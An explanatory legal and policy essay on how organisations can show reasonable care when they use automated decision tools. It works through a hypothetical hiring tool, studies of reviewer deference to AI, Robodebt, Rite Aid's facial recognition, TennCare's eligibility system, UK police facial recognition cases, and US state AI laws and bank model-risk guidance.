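If reviewers never overrule a correct recommendation, then

override rate = tool's error rate × share of errors that reviewers catch

Calder knows only the override rate, so it needs a separate estimate of one of the other two.

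Calder could measure how often its recruiters catch errors by mixing 100 files with deliberately wrong recommendations into their normal work, then withdrawing the files before they affected anyone. Airports test baggage screeners similarly, by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If the recruiters caught 95 of the 100, the tool's real error rate would be about 2%. If they caught 10, it would be about 20%, with a plausible range of about 11% to 36% because there were so few catches.

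The planted errors have to resemble the tool's real ones, because recruiters who catch an obvious error may still miss a subtle one, such as a career gap caused by a parent's illness that the tool has recorded as unemployment. Recruiters may also pay more attention if they know a test is under way, so Calder could tell them that tests happen but not when.

A blind second review uses real files instead of invented cases. Another recruiter judges a random sample without seeing the tool's score, and Calder counts how often the recruiter and the tool disagree. Some disagreement is normal because recruiters also disagree with each other. If two blind recruiters differ on 15% of files, a 17% difference from the tool is no sign of a problem. If they differ from each other on 3% and from the tool on 17%, Calder should find out which judgments are right, perhaps by asking a panel to examine the disputed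 files.

### Experiments on deference

Kyra Wilson and colleagues tested deference to AI advice in hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Names and affiliations on the CVs suggested each candidate's race. Some participants saw recommendations from a simulated AI system, which the researchers had set to favour one racial group to varying degrees. People who had no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the system favoured a group, participants did too, in up to 90% of cases. Some followed the advice even when they rated it as poor or unimportant.

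The participants were not deciding about real jobs and had no colleagues to answer to, so employers' own recruiters might behave differently. The finding is still directly relevant to Calder, because a recruiter who agrees with a biased tool will make the tool's pass rates look like the result of human judgment.

Professional training does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, into two groups. Both worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. One group received correct advice, and the other received advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored about 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second about 73%. Because both groups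 had advice, the experiment compares bad advice with good advice and does not show whether the doctors would have done better alone.

Experience may help reviewers somewhat in catching wrong AI suggestions. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists both classified about 80% correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists classified about 20% correctly and very experienced ones about 45%.

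However, reviewers do not always defer to AI. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found in 2023 that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI system that was more accurate than most of them, and so did not benefit on average from its help. An organisation therefore cannot assume that its reviewers behave like the participants in any of these experiments, and a court should prefer a test of the reviewers who handled the claimant's kind of case.

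### When review makes decisions worse

Human review can also add errors. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied American bail judges who could overrule an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that used a test to hire for low-skilled service jobs, and found that managers who made more exceptions to the test's recommendations hired people who left sooner.

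Review can also make a process less consistent. Two applicants with the same record may get different answers because different recruiters read their files. The risk grows if reviewers have no written policy on exceptions, which Massachusetts said was true of Earnest's underwriters. A claimant could use a pattern of exceptions as evidence of bias, and the organisation would struggle to answer if nobody had recorded the reasons for them.

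This is a good argument against treating every human signature as a safeguard, but a weaker one against review itself. In the bail study, the judges who beat the algorithm were more likely to use relevant information that it did not have. Idaho's reviewers raised 62% of the budgets they reconsidered, presumably including some for people whose needs the form had missed. Review is most likely to help when the reviewer learns something new, as Uber's staff could have done by talking to the drivers.

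Human review also matters for reasons other than accuracy. A driver accused of fraud has an interest in answering the accusation, even if the software is usually right.

Calder's tool rejected 5,600 people last year. Recruiters would need about 467 hours to spend five minutes on each, and the reviews would achieve little if they mostly agreed with the tool. Calder could instead send all applicants a summary of how the tool had read their CVs, invite corrections, and have recruiters read the files of those who reply and those who scored just below 60. Recruiters could also review a random sample of the remaining files blind to estimate how many good candidates the tool was missing.

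## Monitoring and responses to warnings

Soundness depends on the evidence available each time a tool is used. Calder Freight may have had good evidence for its tool when it signed the contract, but it uses the tool every day. Once somebody reports that the software counts time spent caring for a parent as unemployment, Calder makes every later rejection with that knowledge, even though the software has not changed. In a negligence case, a judge would look at what Calder knew, or should have found out, at each date. Idaho lost partly on similar grounds, after failing to recalculate its budget tool.

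The best-documented failure of this kind is Australian. A public inquiry obtained the government's internal advice and could date each warning.

### How Robodebt created false debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system known as Robodebt to recover welfare payments it believed it had overpaid. People on unemployment and student benefits reported their earnings every fortnight, and each payment depended on the earnings for that period. The Department of Human Services compared these reports with tax records, which often gave only a total for the year. If the person did not supply more detail, the department spread the total evenly across the fortnights.

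Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights of the Australian financial year, from July to December, and then loses her job. She earns nothing in the other 13, so her income for the year is A$26,000. She claims benefits from January to June and truthfully reports no income. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

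| January to June | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Supposed debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The department could also add a 10% penalty, which would bring her bill to A$6,435. Both her reports and the tax office's total were correct. The false debt came entirely from assuming she had earned the money evenly. That assumption holds for someone with a steady wage, but the wages of people who claim benefits for part of a year have often stopped. Michigan's fraud software made the same mistake with quarterly earnings.

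She could clear her name with old payslips if she still had them. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the retired judge Catherine Holmes, found that the department's use of averaging did not produce accurate results. Holmes criticized the penalties more harshly. Charging a penalty required evidence that the person had failed to report a change in income, and she wrote that this "seems not to have crossed anyone's mind", in a passage reproduced by Self-Employed Australia.

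### Five years of warnings

| Date | Warning | Response | Time until the government stopped relying on averaging alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2014 | Government lawyers advised that averaging alone did not fit the legislation | The scheme went ahead without a change in the law | 4 years 11 months |
| End of 2016 | Heavy public criticism | The scheme continued | 2 years 11 months |
| March 2017 | A tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | The department did not appeal, and kept averaging | 2 years 8 months |
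| August 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found the practice unlawful | The advice stayed in draft | 1 year 3 months |
| September 2019 | The Solicitor-General advised that the practice was unlawful | The government stopped it that November | 8 weeks |

The tribunal's rulings should have been the hardest warning to ignore. It made many of them, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, and several oversight bodies also held inquiries while the scheme ran. But first-tier decisions were private and bound the department only in the case at hand, so the department could cancel one person's debt and send the next person a demand calculated in the same way. By not appealing, the department avoided the risk of a published ruling with wider effect.

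The reason for the rulings mattered more than their number. A tribunal's finding that the department sent a letter to the wrong address may concern only one case, but a finding that averaging cannot prove a debt applies to every debt calculated by averaging. A careful department would therefore have stopped to consider the first such finding.

Deanna Amato's test case finally brought the question before a court. Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019) reports that the government had claimed A$2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address, added a penalty when she did not reply and seized her tax refund. The Canberra Times reports that the government conceded the week before the hearing, and the Federal Court made orders by consent on 27 November 2019. The court declared the demand invalid because averaged tax data could not establish that she owed the money. Newspapers often describe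 this as a ruling against Robodebt, but the court did not have to decide between competing arguments.

By then the government had claimed A$1.73 billion from more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had wrongly collected more than A$750 million of that from 381,000 people, The New Daily (2023) reports. The government agreed to pay A$112 million, including legal costs, to settle a class action for about 648,000 people, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The payment was for interest on the money it had taken. The often-quoted figure of A$1.2 billion also counts refunds and cancelled debts. Justice Murphy approved the settlement in June 2021 (Federal Court of Australia, 2021). On the evidence he had seen, he thought a massive blunder was more likely than a conspiracy.

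Two years later the Royal Commission had seen more evidence. It could compel documents and witnesses, though it could not hold anyone liable. In a preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Holmes described "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. The Goulburn Post reports that she also found that Stuart Robert, the last minister to run the scheme, had defended it with accuracy statistics he knew could not be right. Robert has said that he worked hard to obtain the legal advice and close the scheme. The claimants' lawyers used the new evidence to reopen the class action, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval.

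### Rite Aid's false alerts

In December 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, applied similar reasoning to the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. From 2012 to 2020, Rite Aid had used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. When the software matched a customer to a watchlist of at least tens of thousands of people, it sent an alert to employees' phones, usually with an instruction to approach the customer and ask them to leave. Rite Aid settled the day the FTC sued but disagreed with the allegations, according to Progressive Grocer, so no court has tested them.

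In its complaint, the FTC (2023) alleges that Rite Aid failed to take reasonable steps to:

- assess the risks to customers, including higher rates of misidentification by race or gender;
- test the software's accuracy before using it;
- keep poor-quality photographs off the watchlist;
- train and supervise the employees who acted on alerts;
- monitor accuracy after launch, including the rate of false alerts.

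The company had some warning before launch, since its first vendor's contract disclaimed any responsibility for misidentification. After a pilot, an internal presentation in favour of expansion listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance".

Rite Aid later moved to software that let employees mark an alert as a "Bad Match", and company policy told them to record an outcome for every alert. From December 2019 to July 2020, they left about two-thirds of the outcomes blank. With that many outcomes missing, nobody can calculate an error rate. For example, if employees recorded outcomes for 10,000 of 30,000 alerts and marked 3,000 as bad matches, the share of false alerts could be anywhere from 10%, if every unrecorded alert was correct, to 77%, if every one was wrong.

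The FTC found strong signs of error by looking at where the alerts occurred. More than 5,000 came from stores over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the watchlist. Employees in the Bronx added one photograph in May 2020, and by July it had triggered more than 1,000 alerts, over 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of those alerts, and every recorded outcome was a bad match, but the photograph stayed on the watchlist. Employees elsewhere stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match.

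The FTC also compared groups without knowing any customer's race. It sorted stores by the largest racial group in the surrounding area, and watchlist entries by whether the name was typically masculine or feminine. Alerts were significantly more likely to have low confidence scores in mainly Black or Asian areas and for feminine names. Low-scoring alerts were more likely to be wrong. The evidence is indirect, since a customer may not belong to the area's largest racial group, but Rite Aid could have made the same comparison while the system was running.

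The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. It needed the approval of the court handling the company's bankruptcy, according to Chain Store Age. If Rite Aid later adopted a similar system, it would have to run a written monitoring programme and train the employees who operated the system. It would have to test the system before use and regularly afterwards, including for differences by race, sex, age and disability. It would also have to tell people when it put them on a watchlist or acted against them, answer their complaints in writing, and stop using the system if it could not control the risks. The company closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban ended, so the programme never went into operation.

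### Tennessee's Medicaid system

Robodebt ended in a concession and the Rite Aid case in a settlement, but a Tennessee case went to trial. In 2019 the state's Medicaid programme, TennCare, launched a computer system built by the consultancy Deloitte to decide who still qualified for health cover. Thirty-five people sued on behalf of everyone who had lost cover. After a five-day trial, Judge Waverly Crenshaw of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee held in a *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) that TennCare had violated due process, the Medicaid Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act.

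Some disabled people keep their right to Medicaid after they stop receiving Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for people with low incomes. The system did not reliably load the data that identified them, so it could treat them as ineligible. It also merged some households. DiJuana Davis shared an old case number with another family, so TennCare sent her letters to the wrong address and cancelled cover for her and her five children when she did not reply. She missed an operation that TennCare had already approved. TennCare could not tell which other families it had mixed up, and relied on them to appeal or reapply.

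| Defect | Correction | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Unreliable data on whether people received SSI | Agency began checking with the Social Security Administration in 2020 | Over a year after launch |
| Missing markers for some disabled adults and widowed people | Agency loaded them properly in April 2023 | Almost four years after launch |
| Forms did not ask about past SSI | Agency added the question in September 2023 | Over four years after launch |
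| Termination notices cited 95 pages of rules instead of the relevant one | Agency changed the notices by December 2022 | Over three years after it recognised the duty |

TennCare argued that the system was designed to consider every category of eligibility, and that wrong results came from bad data, employees' mistakes or isolated defects. It also pointed to its quality checks and the audits it reported to the federal government. Crenshaw answered that TennCare could not separate itself from its software or its workers. He called its response to the defects "lethargic" and wrote, using the system's acronym, "TEDS is flawed, and TennCare knows that it is flawed." TennCare made matters worse by assuring people in its notices that it had considered them for different kinds of cover, including categories that the system could not reliably assess.

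He accepted that the system worked as intended for hundreds of thousands of people, but that did not excuse known errors that affected people in particular disability categories. The partial repairs did not end the case either, because the main faults in the notices and appeals remained.

The claimants failed to prove that TennCare's in-person help for disabled people was inadequate, and Crenshaw excluded their expert on disability access, who had studied four cases chosen by the claimants rather than a random sample. Their successful evidence came mostly from TennCare's own managers and agreed facts about individual cases.

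In September 2024 Crenshaw (2024) confirmed that the ruling was not a final judgment, so the time to appeal had not started. He had sent the parties to mediation over the remedy. The Tennessee Justice Center, which represents the claimants, says the case is not over.

### Evidence that an organisation responded

Johnny Walker's case shows why correcting individual mistakes is not enough. TennCare cancelled his coverage in July 2019, although he received SSI, and rejected his appeal as late. On 10 October his lawyers wrote to the agency's general counsel, and TennCare restored his coverage the next day. But the agency did not start routine checks with the Social Security Administration until 2020, and other faults in the SSI-related categories lasted until 2023.

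An organisation that wants to prove due care should record when it first received a warning, when somebody with authority learned of it, when the fix took effect and when it corrected past decisions. If the warning reached somebody with authority quickly but the fix came much later, the delay points to a decision to wait. A long gap between the first two dates means complaints were not reaching the right person.

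Appeals can provide a warning that a decision process is faulty. Between March 2019 and October 2022, TennCare received 88,604 timely appeals over terminations and renewals, and it resolved 84% in the person's favour without a hearing. That rate can't be applied to all terminations, because people who appeal are not typical, as with Idaho's reconsidered budgets, and some may have won by sending in a missing document. But successful appeals can set a minimum for the share of terminations that were wrong. If an agency ends cover for 100,000 people, 10,000 appeal, and the agency finds that its own errors caused 6,000 of the terminations, at least 6% of all the terminations were wrong. Sorting the 6,000 by cause would show whether many share one defect.

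Complaints are a poorer signal when people do not know what happened to them, so Calder has to measure error rates and pass rates by group itself. It also needs to decide in advance what result will make it act. If it tests the gap between men and women each month at the 5% significance level, it has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year even if the tool treats both groups alike (1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 0.46). Managers who have seen two false alarms will be tempted to dismiss the next alarm. A monthly threshold of 0.4% lowers the yearly chance to about 5%, but Calder will then be slower to notice a small real gap. Because Calder's tool already has a gap, the trigger could be a widening of that gap. Putting the threshold in writing prevents managers from choosing a more convenient one after seeing the figures.

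Someone also has to be able to stop the tool. Kimberly Hagan, TennCare's director of member services, had the final say over the system's design and updates, yet the defects lasted for years. The head of the department that ran Robodebt told the Royal Commission that Robert had at first dismissed her calls to end it, according to the Goulburn Post. Naming a responsible person is weak evidence of care unless that person has a workable substitute for the tool and can suspend it without permission from people the suspension would embarrass. Calder's substitute could be recruiters reading every file until the developer fixes the fault.

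### Whether monitoring helps the other side

A cautious lawyer might advise Calder against this monitoring. If its March report shows the gap widening and Calder keeps using the tool until September, the report will prove that it knew. Without the report, Calder could say it did not know. In Tennessee, the state's knowledge of the defects was central to the ruling. Routine monitoring by engineers would not normally qualify for the privilege that protected Workday's bias tests.

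The FTC treated Rite Aid's lack of monitoring as a failure of care in itself, and it still found signs of the errors in the alert records. In Robodebt, the warnings came from government lawyers, tribunals and the public, so the department would have had notice even if it had measured nothing. The later disclosure of the suppressed warnings helped the claimants obtain a second settlement much larger than the first.

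Delay also increases the harm. If a fault wrongly rejects 20 applicants a month, an employer that catches it after two months has 40 decisions to correct, while one that learns of it from a lawsuit after four years has 960.

The lawyer's advice is more tempting when outsiders have no data. Few of Calder's applicants will ever discover a fault. An employer that looks for a fault and delays fixing it may therefore be worse off in court than one that never looks, unless the law also counts a failure to monitor against the employer. The FTC's complaint took that approach, and so do California's employment regulations.

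Calder can reduce the risk by recording its response next to the warning. Some warnings will be false, and some repairs have to wait for more urgent ones. If Calder investigates the March figures and finds that one advertisement attracted hundreds of men who already worked as supervisors, a note made that month would help explain to a judge why it carried on. TennCare said it had put more urgent changes ahead of correcting its notices, but Crenshaw rejected its justifications as after-the-fact and not credible. A dated record of those priorities might have made the explanation more believable, though it would not have excused three years of notices that broke a clear legal rule.

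## Governance documents and legal presumptions of reasonable care

Calder Freight may also give the judge an AI policy, an impact assessment (a written analysis of whom the tool could harm and how Calder will prevent it) and a statement that it follows the same risk framework as its competitors. These documents show that someone at Calder considered the risks, and when. How much more they prove is an old question, because companies have long defended themselves by pointing to what others in their trade do.

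### Tugs without working radios

In March 1928 two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater in fair weather, and then a gale sank one barge from each tow. The weather bureau had broadcast forecasts of strengthening winds, and four other tows had taken shelter. Both tugs had radio sets, but the sets belonged to the masters and neither worked.

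In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a tug owner argued that the trade had not generally adopted radios. Judge Learned Hand of the Second Circuit held the owner liable anyway. He accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but wrote that a whole trade may lag behind and that some precautions are "so imperative that even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

Hand did not need to go that far, because the trade had no settled custom. One company equipped its tugs with radios, and the others left that to their crews. The Supreme Court of Washington did reject an established custom in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affects about one in 25,000 of them, but the court held two doctors negligent for not testing a patient, because the test was cheap and harmless. Most courts give medical custom more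 weight.

Following custom is evidence of care, but a judge may find it insufficient. Written standards have the same status. In a 2023 ruling that cites Hand, a federal judge in Wisconsin repeated an earlier court's remark that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive".

Even if Calder proves that most employers never calculate their hiring tools' pass rates, it already holds the figures and could calculate its own in an afternoon. If a few competitors do so, the worker's lawyers will compare Calder with the tugs in *The T.J. Hooper*, which were held unseaworthy for lacking working radios even though tugs did not generally carry them.

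### South Wales Police and the vendor's secret

South Wales Police had a data protection impact assessment, an equality impact assessment and a written operating procedure for its live facial recognition system, which compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. Ed Bridges complained that the force had used the system on him in a Cardiff shopping street in December 2017 and at an arena three months later. In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), the English Court of Appeal declared that the force had acted unlawfully, partly because of defects in those documents.

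The data protection assessment discussed privacy and concluded that the system would respect it if officers used it as described. The judges thought some criticisms of the document were unfair. But the force's policies left officers too free to choose whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras. One category, "persons where intelligence is required", could have covered anyone. The assessment did not address the risks of this freedom, so it failed the statutory test. This standard is demanding because a conscientious author who misjudges the law will still produce a defective assessment, whereas a judge in a negligence case might forgive a reasonable legal mistake.

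British public authorities must also have "due regard" to the need to eliminate discrimination. The force completed an "Initial Assessment" of equality in April 2017 but never followed it up. The lower court found no breach because nobody had shown that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal said this "put the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make authorities find out whether it was. The Supreme Court of Canada had reasoned similarly about the prison service's untested risk scores in *Ewert*.

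The force's first answer was that two people, including at least one police officer, had to agree before anyone approached a member of the public. The judges noted that people also misidentify strangers, and that this check gave the force no information about bias in the software.

Its second answer was a police constable's review of 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. He saw no sign of bias, since about 98% of the people in both the true and the false alerts were white north Europeans. The judges pointed out that he did not know who had walked past the cameras without causing an alert. The table shows why this matters. It assumes that the cameras scanned 100,000 people and that 205 of the false alerts concerned white north Europeans and 3 concerned others:

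| Others in the crowd | False alerts among others | False alerts among white north Europeans |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.60% | 0.21% |
| 1,500 | 0.20% | 0.21% |
| 5,000 | 0.06% | 0.22% |

The constable's figures are consistent with the system being three times worse for other groups, equally good for them, or much better. His figures on sex were less reassuring than he thought. Among alerts about women, 82% were false, compared with 66% for men, a gap of about three standard errors. But many of the false alerts about women involved the same two faces, so the usual calculation overstates how certain the gap is.

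The force's third answer was a statement from a manager at NEC, the software's maker. It said that the training photographs included roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide ethnic mix, but that their exact composition was commercially sensitive. Anil Jain, a computer scientist who gave evidence for Bridges, replied that this was not enough to rule out bias. The judges did not resolve the disagreement, but held that the force had "never sought to satisfy themselves, either directly or by way of independent verification". They said NEC's secrecy might be understandable, but the force could not delegate its duty to NEC. They also noted that the force had obtained the manager's statement only after Bridges sued.

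Confidentiality was less of an obstacle than it seemed, because a police force can test a facial recognition system without seeing its training data by sending volunteers of known sex and ethnicity past the cameras. The National Physical Laboratory later ran such a test for the South Wales and London forces. It found no significant differences between groups at the match thresholds the forces used, but more false alerts for Black people at lower thresholds.

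The equality duty binds public authorities, so Calder has no equivalent. The judges also required only reasonable steps. But a judge assessing Calder's care could likewise ask whether Calder did anything to check the developer's assurances.

### What a good policy proves

In February 2024, officers near London Bridge stopped Shaun Thompson, a Black community worker, after the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition software matched him to a photograph of his brother. They threatened to arrest him when he declined to give his fingerprints. He and Silkie Carlo, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, challenged the force's facial recognition policy. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (2026), the High Court dismissed the claim.

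The force adopted the policy in September 2024. It allows three kinds of deployment, sets criteria for the watchlist, and requires senior authorisation and a written assessment of proportionality for each deployment. The judges thought the policy left little room for an officer's "hunch" and did not have the faults they saw in *Bridges*.

The only issue was whether the rules limited officers' discretion clearly enough, and the policy itself is the best possible evidence on that issue. The judges refused to admit expert reports on the technology's geographical reach and effectiveness because neither affected the policy's lawfulness. The claimants did not argue that the force had breached its equality duty, and the officers had stopped Thompson before the policy existed. The ruling therefore provides no evidence that the software is accurate or that officers follow the rules. Page (2026) also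 argues in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the narrow challenge left significant questions unanswered. Starkey (2026) reports in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition* that the claimants planned to appeal.

### Colorado's presumption

Judges decide after the event whether a company's precautions were enough. Colorado's legislature tried to tell companies in advance. Its *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination. If the attorney general sued a deployer that had followed the act, the court would presume that it had used reasonable care. The main steps were:

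- a risk management programme that was reasonable in light of the AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent;
- an impact assessment every year, and within 90 days after a substantial change to the system;
- a yearly review to make sure that the system was not causing discrimination;
- notice to the people affected and, after an adverse decision, the main reasons, a chance to correct wrong data and an appeal.

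The attorney general could rebut the presumption, for example by proving that Calder had found the 15-point gap in its yearly review and done nothing. Because the attorney general would normally have had to prove a lack of care anyway, the presumption shifted the burden less than one might expect from its name. It was also partly circular, since a deployer had to show that its programme was reasonable before the court would presume reasonable care. It was mainly useful as a plan that a company could follow before anyone sued.

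Supporters of such a rule can argue that a company will spend more on prevention if it knows what the law expects, and that the required documents give investigators a place to start. Businesses disliked the broad risk management and assessment duties, according to Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but urged lawmakers to "significantly improve" it, as National Law Review reported at the time. He was uneasy that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of the user's intent.

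The opposite worry is that deployers will do only what the list requires. The impact assessment had to describe "any metrics" the deployer used to evaluate performance, so a deployer that used none had little to describe. The required contents did not include a validation study, and Calder could have filled in much of the form from the developer's sales material. This worry is the stronger objection to the presumption as a rule of evidence, although it would have been hard for Calder to do the yearly review honestly without noticing its pass rates.

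No court ever applied the presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's AI act. Legislators postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026, and the AI company x.AI challenged the act in federal court. On 27 April the court temporarily blocked enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the act that summer (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*, 2026). On 14 May Governor Polis signed a law replacing it.

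### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), drops the duty of care, the risk programme, the impact assessments and the presumption of reasonable care. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that x.AI's challenge could delay it.

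An employer like Calder will have to tell applicants that it uses a tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must describe the tool's role in plain language and explain how she can ask for more information. She can have wrong personal data corrected and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, and have enough information about the tool. The reviewer must also consider the primary evidence without defaulting to the tool's output. Calder must keep records that demonstrate compliance.

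The legislature stated twice that complying with the act is no defence to a claim under another law. Perfect notices will therefore not protect Calder if its tool discriminates. In a state discrimination case, the court will divide fault between Calder and the developer. The act also voids contract terms that would make one of them pay for discrimination that the other committed.

The case for the change is that it gives the worker something she can use. A notice and a second look may correct the error about her career gap, whereas an impact assessment in Calder's files would not. It would also be easier for her to prove that a notice never arrived than that a risk programme was unreasonable. But nobody has to look for a gap between men's and women's results before the tool does harm, and individual applicants are badly placed to spot one. Only the attorney general can enforce the act's duties,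 and until 2030 must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action.

### Texas and California

Governance documents also have a role in Texas, but the state's prohibition is narrower. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a disparate impact alone does not prove that intent. The act creates a rebuttable presumption that a company used reasonable care, without requiring the list of steps that Colorado did.

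The act also protects a company that discovers its own violation in certain ways, such as through testing or feedback. An internal review counts if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. As worded, the defence covers a company whose review found the problem, so a framework that exists only on paper should not qualify, though lawyers often describe this as a defence for following the framework. The defence would do little for Calder in any case, because the worker does not allege intent and a Texas statute cannot defeat a federal claim under Title VII.

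California's 2025 employment regulations let either side rely on anti-bias testing or the lack of it, without creating a presumption or a list. The "recency" and "scope" of the testing are relevant, as are its results and the employer's response. A test from three model versions ago would therefore count for less than a recent one, and a good test that Calder ignored could count against it.

California's rule is close to Hand's approach to custom. It is less predictable than Colorado's presumption, because Calder cannot know in advance how much testing a judge will consider enough, but it is harder to satisfy with paperwork. The rule does not require testing, but an employer that has not tested can expect the worker's lawyers to point that out.

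### Bank guidance on models

Banks have the most developed written practice for checking statistical models. From 2011 they worked from a supervisory letter, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026 three federal regulators replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Davis Polk's *Key changes under federal banking agencies' revised model risk* (2026) describes the new approach as more principles-based.

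The guidance asks a bank to put most effort into the models that matter most, judged by their purpose and by how much business depends on them. The bank should then validate each one in three ways:

- **Conceptual soundness.** Do the design, assumptions and data make sense?
- **Outcomes analysis.** Did the model's predictions match what happened?
- **Ongoing monitoring.** Does it still perform as customers and markets change?

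A bank should normally validate a model before first using it, but a bank with an urgent need may start earlier if it warns the people concerned and considers limits on the model's use.

The most useful idea for a judge is "effective challenge", which means criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get them fixed. Suppose a lender's statistician reports that the credit model relies on stale data, and the head of lending can ignore her. She has the expertise and perhaps the independence, but her criticism is not effective challenge because she lacks the standing to get the model fixed.

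A vendor may withhold its code or data, but the bank should still learn how the product works, test its results and have it validated. The judges in *Bridges* reached a similar position under an equality statute.

The new guidance is looser than the old. SR 11-7 called for a review of each model at least once a year, but SR 26-2 leaves the timing to the bank. SR 26-2 also narrows the definition of model risk from the potential for adverse consequences generally to the potential for "adverse financial consequences". Wrongly refusing a creditworthy borrower may cost the bank very little, so a lender could manage its model risk well under this definition and still treat the borrower unfairly.

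The regulators state that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. The borrower therefore cannot sue for a breach of SR 26-2, but his expert could cite it as evidence of what careful lenders do, much as Hand relied on the masters who took shelter. The lender could cite its own compliance, and the judge could accept or reject either argument.

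The guidance does not cover generative AI, which produces text or images, or agentic AI, which carries out tasks with some independence. The regulators explain in a footnote that these models are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leave each bank to choose suitable controls. If the lender uses a language model to read applicants' bank statements and passes the extracted income to an ordinary scoring model, the guidance covers only the scoring model. A misread salary would still make the score wrong, as a bad formula would.

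There is a case for waiting, since detailed rules might be out of date within a year. Meanwhile, neither a lender nor a claimant can use this guidance as a benchmark for the lender's newest tools. The lender could still apply the same principles voluntarily, for example by having staff read a sample of statements and compare their figures with the model's.

### Working programmes and paper ones

Hand had to assess a paper safeguard as well as the missing radios. The barge owner's contracts with the cargo owners excused it from liability if it had used "reasonable means" to make the barges seaworthy. It had an agent in charge of their upkeep, and somebody had examined the pumps. But the pumps failed in weather that the barges should have survived, and Hand found the examinations "perfunctory". He inferred this largely from the failure itself. That reasoning is safer for a pump that fails in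 an ordinary gale than for a tool that is known to make occasional mistakes.

In *Faragher v. City of Boca Raton* (1998), a lifeguard claimed that her supervisors had sexually harassed her. In some harassment cases, an employer can defend itself by proving that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct the behaviour, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the help available. The city had a written policy against harassment, but it had never distributed the policy to the beach staff, and the policy did not assure employees that they could bypass a harassing supervisor when they complained. The Supreme Court held that the city could not establish reasonable care.

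Governance documents can also fail to reach the people responsible for oversight. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a shareholder sued the directors of Blue Bell, whose contaminated ice cream had killed three people. The defendants pointed to safety manuals, audits and government inspections. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because, on the facts alleged, the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The court was assessing the complaint, not weighing evidence, but its reasoning would apply to an AI policy that requires monthly bias reports without assigning anyone to read them.

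The judges in *Bridges* stressed that an authority must consider equality rigorously and with an open mind, both before and while it adopts a policy, and that this is "not a question of ticking boxes". Records can reveal box-ticking when they contradict the policy. For example, the FTC alleged that Rite Aid left most alert outcomes blank, contrary to its policy.

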